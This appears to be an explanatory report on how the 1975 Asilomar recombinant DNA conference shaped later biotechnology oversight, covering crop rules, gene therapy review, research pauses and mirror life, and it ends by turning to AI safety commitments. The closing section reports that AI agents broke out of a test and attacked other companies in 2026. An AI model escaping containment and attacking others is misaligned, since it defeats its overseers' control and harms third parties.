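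The department would like to go further than it did in 2020. In USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), published in May, officials wrote that decades of reviews had shown no materially different set of risks in engineered plants and microbes. They asked the public whether APHIS should stop distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones and regulate both under its general rules for plant pests. Those reviews are good evidence about the kinds of plants that companies have submitted, but weaker evidence about kinds that nobody has made yet. To survive a court challenge, any new rule will need to show that officials considered this difference.

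Europe has moved toward the product principle. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that organisms made with new mutation techniques, including gene editing, fell under the existing law on genetically modified organisms. A plant with one edited DNA letter could therefore face the same approval process as one with a bacterial gene. In June 2026 the European Parliament and member governments agreed to change this.

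The new regulation covers plants that developers make by editing DNA at chosen places or by adding genes from plants that could interbreed with them. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out two categories:

- Category 1 is for plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Regulators will verify the plant's status and then largely treat it like a conventional plant, though seed bags must carry a label. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide cannot qualify.
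- Category 2 is for plants with larger or more complicated changes. These remain under the strict rules, with risk assessment, authorization and labeling, and a member country may forbid farmers to grow them.

The law took effect on July 16, 2026, but the European Commission will apply it only from July 17, 2028. *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a Parliament announcement reprinted by Europe Sun, describes the change as a shift from regulating how a plant was made to regulating its final genetic makeup. That is true of Category 1, but organic farmers may not use plants from either category, whatever their genetic makeup. Two plants with the same weedkiller tolerance will also face different rules if one was produced by editing and the other by crossing. The American rules now in force depend on the method too, so in late 2026 neither government fully follows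 the product principle, though officials on both sides have endorsed it.

### Which Asilomar ideas reached product law

The principle that precautions should match the estimated risk lasted best. Under the Framework, regulators sorted microbes into those that needed full review, those that needed only a report, and those that needed neither. Some of the scientists' specific judgments also carried over. Asilomar had placed combinations of bacteria that already exchange genes in nature in its lowest risk class. In 1986 federal officials asked whether these combinations should also be exempt from product review, and offered to use NIH's list of them. They cited *E. coli* K-12 as a safe strain of a species that can cause disease.

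European contained-use law kept even more of the scientists' rules. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim (2020), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, report that many countries used the NIH Guidelines as the starting point for their rules on laboratory work. EU Monitor's *Directive 1990/219* (1990), the European Community's directive on the contained use of engineered microbes, required researchers to notify an authority, in detail that depended on the risk, and to get consent for the most dangerous work. Unlike NIH's power, the authority's did not depend on funding the work.

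The organizers of Asilomar had also expected to start with strict rules and adjust them as evidence came in. The equivalent for crops is stepwise release, in which a developer moves from the laboratory to a greenhouse, then a small plot and finally open fields. In 1986 American officials described this as researchers' normal practice. European ministers made it a principle of their directive, which let a developer take the next step only if the results of the last one showed it was safe. Asilomar probably doesn't deserve sole credit for the idea, because plant breeders were testing new varieties on small plots long before 1975.

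The list of forbidden experiments did not carry over to product regulation. Regulators review each application and decide whether to allow it, and they rarely ban a whole class of organisms beforehand. Scientists also lost their power to decide. They still advise the EPA and other agencies, but agency officials make the decisions under statutes, and opponents can challenge those decisions in court.

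Biological containment survived only in a reduced form. During field trials, researchers may cover or remove a plant's flowers to keep its pollen from spreading, but crops have to be able to live outdoors. On August 28, 2026, USDA deregulated an American chestnut that researchers at the State University of New York had engineered to tolerate blight, the disease that destroyed most of the country's wild chestnuts. ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026) identifies the tree as Darling 54. Its developers hope the new gene will spread through the eastern forests, the kind of outcome that the weakened organisms of 1976 were meant to prevent.

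## What became of the committee the scientists asked for?

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) lost most of its original work within about fifteen years. NIH had exempted most laboratory experiments from review by 1982, and in 1991 it left releases of engineered organisms to the Agriculture Department and the EPA. By then the committee had begun reviewing trials that transferred genes into patients, and for several years no researcher at an NIH-funded institution could start such a trial without its review. A doctor had already tried gene transfer in patients in 1980, while his university was still considering a similar plan.

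### Martin Cline's two patients

In July 1980 Martin Cline, who headed the division for blood diseases and cancer at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), treated two patients with beta-thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He hoped to give them enough cells with working genes to ease the disease.

Cline had asked a UCLA committee in May 1979 to review a similar plan for sickle cell disease, and a year later it had not decided. The rest of this account comes from *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the ruling on his later appeal by the Departmental Appeals Board of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH. An Israeli committee approved an experiment without recombinant DNA, after asking both UCLA and NIH whether the NIH Guidelines applied. Cline used recombinant genes anyway, because he thought they would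 work better, and told the Israeli doctors by telephone once he was home. In Italy, the head of one hospital division gave oral approval. When Cline returned, he learned that UCLA had rejected his plan because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

UCLA asked Cline that October to step down temporarily as division chief, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). Donald Fredrickson, still the NIH director, assigned the investigation to a group of NIH employees rather than the RAC. The group found that Cline had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules that protect research subjects. NIH withheld $162,283 from a grant for gene transfer in mice, required advance approval of his future recombinant DNA work, and sent its report to the people who would review his future applications.

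Cline complained that UCLA's review had been slow and lacked expertise. He also argued that genes not joined to other DNA, which the Guidelines didn't cover, would have had much the same biological effect. He may have been right, and rules that cover a technique rather than its effects usually have this weakness. But he had told the Israelis one thing and done another, and the board upheld the penalties in August 1982.

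Cline had paid for the treatments with nonfederal money, but the Guidelines still applied because UCLA received NIH funding. The penalties hurt him because his laboratory also received NIH funding. NIH could have done little to penalize a doctor at a company.

### The RAC takes up gene therapy

In November 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics published *Splicing Life*, a report on human genetic engineering. It described three options for overseeing gene therapy, one of which was to adapt the RAC. The RAC debated for two years whether to accept the job, then set up a working group under bioethicist LeRoy Walters. By mid-1985 the group had written the "Points to Consider", which listed what researchers had to cover in a proposal, including the laboratory and animal evidence, the design of the trial, and what patients would be told before they consented.

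The Asilomar organizers kept human genetic engineering off their agenda in 1975, partly because nobody could do it yet. Ten years later their committee took up the part that was becoming practical, changes to a patient's body cells that the patient's children would not inherit. In 1990 Michael Blaese, French Anderson and colleagues at NIH carried out the first authorized trial, giving a four-year-old girl with a severe immune deficiency her own white blood cells with a working gene added.

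Each early proposal went to the working group, which had become a subcommittee, then to the full RAC in public, and finally to the NIH director. NIH's counts of the proposals the RAC had approved by 1995 differ. Amy Patterson, who ran NIH's biotechnology office, gave 149 in her Senate testimony (Patterson, 2000), while an NIH working group counted 113 a few months later.

### Two reviewers for one trial

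The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had legal power over every experimental treatment, and in 1991 it published its own guidance on gene therapy. Most trials therefore needed two federal approvals.

| | RAC and NIH, until 1997 | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Those at institutions with NIH money for recombinant DNA work | All |
| Who had to answer | The researcher | The sponsor, often a company |
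| Speed | Meetings every three months | A decision within 30 days |
| Openness | Public debate and public records | Confidential by law |
| Power | Approval as a condition of NIH funding | Could forbid or halt any trial |

The RAC could publicly question whether a trial was ethical, but it had no legal power to stop one that did not depend on NIH. The FDA could stop any trial, but outsiders rarely learned its reasons.

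As experience grew, NIH gradually reduced what the RAC had to review. From 1993, members could review a single-patient treatment in writing between meetings. In 1994 NIH allowed faster review of familiar kinds of trial, and in 1995 it left everything that was not novel to the FDA. A review committee appointed that year by NIH's director, Harold Varmus, still called gene therapy a "special development" in medicine and wanted the RAC to keep debating novel trials in public (NIH, *Executive Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, 1995).

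### Varmus tries to close the committee

Varmus went much further the next spring. BioCentury's *NIH terminating the RAC* (1996) reported in May that he had decided to "pull the plug" on the committee, and on July 8 he formally proposed abolishing it. Under his plan, the FDA would have sole authority over individual trials. A new panel of six to ten people would replace the 25-member RAC, and NIH would hold occasional policy conferences.

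His reasons were that the RAC duplicated the FDA's work and that doctors and investors could mistake its approval, which concerned safety, for an endorsement of the science. NIH thought some early trials were badly designed and rested on too little animal work. The industry's trade association agreed about the duplication, telling the newsletter BioWorld that companies faced two regulatory reviews when one would be enough.

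NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), the notice that followed in November, breaks down the 71 written comments by type of sender. Forty-one comments opposed abolishing the RAC and 20 favored it. Patient groups opposed abolition 6 to 0 and consumer groups 4 to 0. Comments were almost evenly split on the narrower question of whether the RAC should stop approving trials, with 24 against and 23 in favor. All eleven industry comments on that question were in favor.

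Members of Congress and bioethicists also pressed Varmus, according to BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise*, and he kept the committee. Its defenders had argued mostly that the public needed an open forum, and he gave them one. But he cut the committee to 15 members. He also took away its power to approve trials, even though the comments were evenly split.

When the committee met in December 1996, for the first time in a year, some members feared that it would serve no purpose without approval power. But they voted 12 to 0, with two abstentions, to call the plan a reasonable compromise, BioWorld reported. The change took effect in October 1997. Researchers still had to register each trial with NIH, present novel ones to the RAC if asked, and report any serious harm to patients.

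### Jesse Gelsinger

The RAC approved a trial at the University of Pennsylvania while it still had the power to do so. James Wilson's institute wanted to treat OTC deficiency, a rare inherited liver disorder that lets poisonous ammonia build up in the blood. The researchers disabled an adenovirus, a relative of a common cold virus, so that it could not multiply, and put a working gene into it. The trial tested only safety, at rising doses, so nobody expected the volunteers to benefit.

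The RAC discussed the trial at length in December 1995. According to Steinbrook's textbook chapter *The Gelsinger Case*, some members disliked giving the virus to adults with mild disease, and some disliked infusing so much of it straight into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to put it into the general bloodstream instead, and the RAC approved the trial by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions. Nobody told the RAC when the FDA asked for the liver route after all in 1997. The FDA's reasoning was that the virus would travel to the liver anyway and might do less harm to the rest of the body if it went there directly.

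Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and controlled his mild form of the disease with diet and drugs. On September 13, 1999, he received about 38 trillion virus particles through a catheter into the liver. He died four days later. He was the last of 18 volunteers and the first person whose death doctors attributed directly to gene transfer.

The RAC's own review, *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002), concluded that the virus had probably set off an overwhelming immune reaction. The dose seemed to have exceeded what the liver could take up and spilled into the rest of the body. This suggests the dose mattered more than the route, so the RAC's original condition might not have saved him. Still, the case shows that the committee's conditions meant little when it could not follow up on them.

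FDA inspectors found a series of failures at Penn:

- Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly on the day of the infusion for him to qualify.
- Earlier volunteers had suffered liver damage serious enough that the researchers should have paused the trial, and they had not promptly told the FDA.
- Monkeys had died after much larger doses of a similar virus, and the consent form did not mention it.
- The team had changed the trial plan several times without telling the FDA.

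Wilson also held 30 percent of Genovo, a company that gave his institute more than $4 million a year and had rights to market his discoveries. The consent form mentioned a financial interest in one sentence, without amounts. He denied that money had influenced any clinical decision.

### Hundreds of missing reports

After the death, NIH asked everyone using adenoviruses in patients for their safety data. Researchers reported 691 serious adverse events, meaning deaths, hospital stays and other grave problems, whatever the cause. NIH had previously seen 39 of them, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, a digest of press coverage. California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS* reported in March 2000 that NIH had since raised the total to 970.

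Most of the volunteers were very ill, and Patterson told senators that the events came largely from their diseases, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects such as fever. But some were clearly important. One hospital suspended a cancer trial in June 1999 after three of its first six patients died, and NIH learned of this only after Gelsinger's death.

William Raub, an HHS official, testified that a joint analysis by the FDA and NIH had found that researchers had reported properly and on time to the FDA (Raub 2000). But the FDA could not normally publish those reports, and the NIH, which could, did not have them. FDA staff needed special permission from the head of their agency to describe their early findings on the Penn trial at a public RAC meeting.

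Some researchers who reported to only one agency said they thought the duty to report to the other had lapsed when the RAC lost its approval power, and a few admitted that publicity could frighten investors. Walters told the Senate that researchers had stopped taking the RAC seriously, according to California Healthline. Patterson answered that the duty came from the Guidelines, had never changed, and appeared in a letter that NIH sent to every investigator. She was right about the rule, but her answer does not explain why so many people ignored it. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), written by an outside panel, says the loss of power probably sent a message that the committee's advice was unimportant.

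Walters's explanation is plausible but incomplete. We can't tell from the totals whether researchers reported better before 1997, and the RAC's condition on the Penn trial had not held even when the committee had its full powers. The simplest difference is that the FDA could shut down a trial. Patterson told the senators that NIH could suspend or end grants over missing reports, a power it had used against Cline. But the steps she said it had taken so far were milder, such as telling institutions to review their own procedures.

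The FDA also performed poorly in the case. Its officials told the Senate that they had relied on researchers' written reports instead of inspections because they were short of staff, which is how they missed the violations at Penn. But the agency had the power to act. It halted every trial at Wilson's institute in January 2000 and later moved to disqualify him from clinical research. In 2005 Penn and the Children's National Medical Center each paid the government a little over $500,000 in civil settlements, and Wilson accepted limits on his work with patients until 2010. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

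The RAC could discuss the trial in public, which the FDA could not do. Paul Gelsinger, Jesse's father, defended the Penn doctors for months. He changed his mind at the RAC's public meeting in December 1999, where he learned that "there was never any efficacy in humans".

The outside panel considered restoring the RAC's approval power. When pressed, RAC members said they mainly wanted to finish their review before anyone treated a patient. Because the FDA had to answer within 30 days and the RAC met only quarterly, some novel trials had begun before the RAC discussed them. The panel recommended that local committees withhold approval until the RAC had finished its review, but did not recommend restoring the RAC's veto.

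### The end of case-by-case review

The RAC continued to review gene therapy for almost twenty years. According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, it handled 50 to 100 proposals a year and discussed about a fifth of them in public. In 2014 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended cutting back these reviews, and NIH did so in 2016.

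In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA jointly argued that gene therapy no longer needed special oversight, according to *Sunset on the RAC*, a commentary by Mastroianni and a colleague. James Wilson, by then the editor of a gene therapy journal, agreed and thought it was the right time for the committee to leave, Medical Xpress reported in *Is the end of the recombinant DNA Advisory Committee a good thing* (2018).

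NIH (2019) made the change final that April. Researchers no longer had to send NIH their trial plans or reports of harm to patients, and the RAC stopped reviewing individual trials. In the 43 comments on the proposal, some ethicists and local committee members said that the RAC was the only open forum for these decisions, or that they relied on its expertise. NIH replied that there was too little evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other research, and that local committees should be able to do their job without the RAC.

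The case was much stronger than in 1996, because the FDA had approved gene therapies for sale and had decades of experience with the trials. But the public lost information when NIH stopped updating the database of trials and adverse events that it and the FDA had opened in 2004 in response to Gelsinger's death. NIH acknowledged that other kinds of clinical research had no database as detailed, but treated this as a reason to stop.

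NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC, and asked it to discuss new biotechnologies in general. It had no trials to review and no role in the Guidelines. According to another report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, praised a plan that members presented to him for rebuilding trust in clinical research, and the members then learned that the meeting would be their last. This was probably the meeting that NIH (2025) had announced for September 29, 2025. HHS ended 75 advisory committees that year, 49 of them at NIH, according to Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*. In August 2026 NIH's website still described NExTRAC as active.

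### What still operates

The NIH Guidelines are still in force, though the committee that wrote them no longer exists. Following them remains a condition of NIH funding, and NIH has kept adding to them. In April 2024, it set containment rules for laboratory work on gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow (NIH 2024).

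Institutional biosafety committees handle most of the daily oversight. They check containment for recombinant DNA experiments, and since 2019 they have been the only bodies that apply the Guidelines to individual gene therapy trials. Since June 2025 they have had to post their minutes online, which partly restores the openness lost when the RAC's reviews ended.

NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines altogether. It started a "Biosafety Modernization Initiative" in September 2025 and published a draft policy on August 19, 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The comment period closed on October 19, and the current Guidelines apply until NIH issues a final version. NIH (2026) sets out the main differences:

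| | Current Guidelines | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Biohazards to people, including natural disease agents and toxins as well as modified organisms |
| Engineered plants | Covered | Not covered |
| Low-risk experiments | The local committee as a whole must review those that need approval | One member may approve some kinds |
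| Lowering containment | NIH must approve | Local committee decides, except for the first request involving the more dangerous agents |
| Accident reports | Available on request | Posted on the institution's website, including minor ones |

The largest change is in what the rules cover, because the Guidelines leave out pathogens that nobody has engineered. Many institutions already had their committees review all work on pathogens. The draft would make that the national rule, but would still list modified organisms as a separate category.

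NIH's policy office wrote the draft after six regional listening sessions and more than two hundred comments, whereas in 1975 the members of the RAC voted on the text themselves.

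## Have biologists managed to repeat Asilomar since?

Biologists have rarely agreed to stop their own experiments since 1974. Flu researchers did so in January 2012, and Grady (2012) called such suspensions "almost unheard of" in her *New York Times* report, *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*. The only earlier American case she listed was the recombinant DNA pause. Scientists have since called for restraint in editing inheritable human genes and in building "mirror" bacteria, and in February 2025 some of them met at Asilomar again for the conference's fiftieth anniversary.

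| | Who called for restraint | What they wanted to stop | Did it hold? | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven American scientists | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Local committees under NIH rules |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Making H5N1 flu spread more easily among mammals | Yes, for a year | The US government, for work it funds |
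| Genome editing, 2015 | Scientists at two meetings | Creating babies with edited genes | Until 2018 | National governments and courts |
| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Creating mirror organisms | So far, but nobody can build one yet | Mostly funders |
| Anniversary meeting, 2025 | Groups of participants, in 27 texts | Varied; one text opposed creating mirror life | The meeting made no joint commitment | Nobody is bound by the texts |

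### Flu that spreads between ferrets

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. They had already submitted their papers when the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. The board first wanted the journals to leave out some details, then reversed itself in March 2012.

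On January 20, 2012, during this argument, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. The infectious-disease news service CIDRAP reported in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* that the board's chair had promoted the idea together with the two team leaders. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the signers would do no H5N1 research "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals" and would stop experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

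The signers of the Berg letter wanted time to find out whether their work was dangerous. The flu researchers had already made their viruses and defended the work as safe and important, so they mainly wanted time to persuade other people.

The pause on research with modified H5N1 viruses lasted a year, and Epstein (2025) mentions no breach of it in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. On January 23, 2013, 40 scientists declared it over. They supported resuming the work in countries that had dealt with the safety issues, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). The scientists themselves judged which countries had done so. HHS, the department that includes NIH, published its rules for funding such work four weeks later.

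Those rules set seven conditions. The first required that the virus be one that could arise naturally. Epstein considers this condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never arise naturally cannot prepare anyone for a natural outbreak, and such a virus could cause a pandemic only by escaping the laboratory. In 1976 NIH had mostly asked how to contain an experiment, but the flu rules also required officials to ask whether it was worth doing.

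In 2014 federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of the accidents involved an engineered virus, but they reopened the argument. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly measured the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, whose members included both leaders of the ferret studies, replied that such work was safe and essential. In 1974 the leading recombinant DNA researchers and the people worried about their work had signed the same letter, but in 2014 the two sides were in rival groups and the government had to choose between them.

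On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped funding research that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work. The halt lasted until December 2017 at the Department of Health and Human Services, which then began sending such proposals to a department-level review.

By Epstein's count, only four proposals reached that review in about seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, funded the safer part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

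A broader American policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, directing its science office to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The new policy appeared in late July 2026.

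The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could do serious harm to society and that seeks or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more contagious. Another is resistance to useful drugs, which the 1974 Berg letter also covered. Researchers must assess their own proposals in writing, and a single independent body reviews the uncertain cases. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that potentially dangerous projects would stay paused until the agency had its own procedures.

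Like the NIH Guidelines, the policy cannot stop privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science grants must report risky work that others fund. Officials conceded in a footnote that ending all such research would require a new law.

### The genome-editing condition that He Jiankui ignored

In January 2015 Jennifer Doudna, who helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, gathered scientists in Napa, California, to discuss its use in people. She modeled the effort on Asilomar, and Paul Berg and David Baltimore took part. The group's main concern was germline editing, which changes genes that a patient's children will inherit. The Asilomar organizers had set that subject aside. In March 2015 the group published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged any attempt at germline editing in patients for the time being.

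In December 2015, the organizers of the First International Summit on Human Gene Editing, held in Washington, said it would be irresponsible to proceed with clinical use of germline editing until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus" in favor of the proposed use. They did not say who would measure the consensus or what would happen to someone who ignored these conditions.

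In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Critics immediately pointed out in a *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) that the 2015 conditions had been meant to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019.

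The conditions that had made the 1974 pause possible were missing. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and the summit's organizers did not fund He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, so they had no grant to withdraw from him. Only the Chinese authorities had the kind of power over him that NIH had used against Martin Cline.

Many scientists cited the 2015 statements when they condemned He Jiankui, so the statements gave them a standard to apply afterwards. But the statements could not stop someone determined to go ahead, and in germline editing a single violation creates a person who may pass the change on to their children.

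### Bacteria that nobody can build yet

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first warnings to 1992, but notes that American, European and Chinese funders still supported projects to create mirror life, some as recently as 2019.

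The recent alarm about mirror life began partly with the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy. Someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking into the danger, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began paying for research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT on this and other biosecurity questions. GESDA's panel report *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) includes the question of who "funds the alarm". That is a fair question, but some of the scientists who later joined the warning had spent years trying to build mirror life, and they gave up that goal.

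In December 2024, 38 scientists published the warning in *Science*, along with a 300-page technical report. They argued that human and animal immune systems might not recognize mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and amoebae that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in many kinds of animals and perhaps plants. The scientists thought it might be possible to make mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years. They wrote that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence showed otherwise. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this more unequivocal than earlier calls for moratoriums on human gene editing or human-animal embryos.

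They also considered the solution Brenner had offered in 1975, a weakened organism. Some of them explained in an essay for Think Global Health that a mirror bacterium could be made to depend on nutrients found only in a laboratory. But once such a bacterium existed, a person with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the safeguard. Biological containment protects against accidents, but they also worried about deliberate misuse.

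The request did not cover individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs. As in 1974, the narrow scope made it easier to accept. But the boundary is hard to draw, because longer mirror proteins and DNA strands are steps toward a mirror cell. The scientists who made the request think science will probably need some restrictions on complete mirror genomes, but say it is unclear what the rules should be. Some biologists worry that a broad ban on enabling research could cover much of biochemistry.

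Governments and international bodies have taken up the warning quickly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that by February 2026 funders were refusing to support the work, Britain had issued guidance, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had called for a moratorium. In March, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to build mirror life was growing. The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. Researchers may still design such organisms on a computer, since the policy generally does not prohibit purely computational work.

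The scientists who issued the warning know of nobody who still aims to create mirror life. But in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) think some scientists may pursue it anyway because they doubt the danger or believe they can control it. They want the United States to commit clearly to never developing mirror life and to work with China on shared restraint. They also reject the Asilomar approach of adjusting rules as evidence comes in, because containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

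*Mirror Life*, an essay on the controversy, describes the argument of one skeptic, a writer named Titus, that scares over recombinant DNA, engineered crops and synthetic cells repeatedly led to calls for bans, while the disasters never came. That is a good reason to distrust a frightening scenario that rests on imagination alone. But nobody could safely run feeding studies on a mirror bacterium, as researchers did with K-12. Experiments with mirror molecules can still check parts of the argument that such a bacterium would be dangerous. Scientists have also lost little by holding back so far, because nobody has had to give up an experiment that was ready to run.

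### Back at Asilomar

The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology meeting took place from February 23 to 26, 2025. More than 300 people attended, about twice as many as in 1975. They discussed pathogens and biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biology, synthetic cells, and engineered organisms outside the laboratory. The organizers did not seek a single statement. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that participants instead spent three months drafting and revising short appeals, called entreaties, and published the 27 that at least 10 percent of attendees had endorsed.

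In one entreaty, participants condemned biological weapons, which the 1975 organizers had kept off the agenda. In another, they proposed data access levels for AI models in biology, modeled on the graded containment of laboratories. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a third, which opposes creating mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". It repeated a two-month-old warning and is the only entreaty in these accounts calling for scientists to give up a specific research goal.

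The low threshold let people publish proposals that most participants had not endorsed, so no government could treat the entreaties as the agreed view of the field, as NIH had treated the Asilomar statement in 1975. The 2025 organizers allowed more subjects and more disagreement than Berg's committee had, and the meeting produced no common rules.

The wider guest list did not satisfy the critics. In GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), 49 organizations and 41 individuals disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy and said scientists must not regulate themselves. A participant from the campaign group Save Our Seeds wrote on GMWatch that it felt "rather surreal" to hear so much about winning back public trust when nobody asked why people had lost it. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, was more enthusiastic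 but noted that few Africans attended.

### Model or myth?

Hurlbut argues that scientists have turned Asilomar into a "near-mythic" precedent in which researchers take responsibility, the public trusts them, and society benefits. He thinks this may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but breeds distrust in the long run. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, criticizes Asilomar in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*. She says the meeting reinforced the idea that only people with scientific expertise should guide the rules and that physical risk should be the main concern. Governments and farmers in poorer countries later fought over matters the scientists at Asilomar had not foreseen, such as patents.

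*Governing with public engagement*, a study of genome-editing policy, finds that Berg, Baltimore and others traced the field's history back to Asilomar partly to present it as a story of scientists taking responsibility. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO, the European biologists' organization, similarly cited in planning documents from 1978 to 2002 its role in the recombinant DNA debate to argue for its importance as an expert adviser.

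Baskin and colleagues defended the model in 2016. They acknowledged that recent events, including the flu funding halt and the laboratory accidents of 2014, seemed to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they argued that the NIH Guidelines prove it is possible. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall likewise call Asilomar a "remarkable success story" and a precedent for new problems. But Baskin and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet matched the openness of the 1970s. A model that nobody has reproduced in forty years can show that self-regulation is possible, but it gives little reason to expect scientists to manage it next time.

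Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to test. The protests after He's announcement fit it well, because critics complained that scientists had promised to police themselves and failed. But distrust of virus research has another obvious source, the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

The mirror-life case also counts against the idea that scientists invoke Asilomar mainly to keep decisions for themselves. The scientists who warned about mirror life wrote that scientific self-restraint "is not enough" and asked for durable policy. A biotechnology researcher interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* likewise complained that "we can't get anyone else to govern us". Parthasarathy's criticism still applies to the first step, because scientists chose the danger to discuss and framed it as a physical risk.

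### A handful of cases

In the flu, genome-editing and mirror-life cases, scientists asked colleagues to avoid only a narrow set of experiments, and they could not punish anyone who refused. The restraint held when the people able to do the work had agreed to it, or when nobody could do the work yet. It failed when someone outside the group had the skills and the motive. Government agencies then took over much of the enforcement, usually through grants, so privately funded research was largely uncovered.

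These similarities rest on very few cases. Only the flu pause is close enough to 1974 to compare, since its signers stopped work they were able to do and later resumed it. Their agreement settled much less, though, and the two sides were arguing again within two years. The record is also incomplete, because a scientist who quietly drops a risky project leaves no public trace.

Lawmakers created many of the strictest controls on dangerous biology. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces American limits on access to dangerous germs to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail. Congress passed a law the next year and added criminal penalties after the anthrax letters of 2001. Biologists commented on the draft regulations but had not called for the controls.

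## What voluntary safety rules has the AI field made, and how well are they holding in 2026?

Like the biologists, AI developers have tried to limit their own work before any law required it. They began in 2017 with general principles. By 2024 the largest companies had promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back any model they could not make safe enough. They have kept these promises unevenly. In the summer of 2026 AI agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies, and several chief executives then said the whole industry should slow down. Meanwhile, lawmakers are writing some of the voluntary practices into law.

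### From principles to promises

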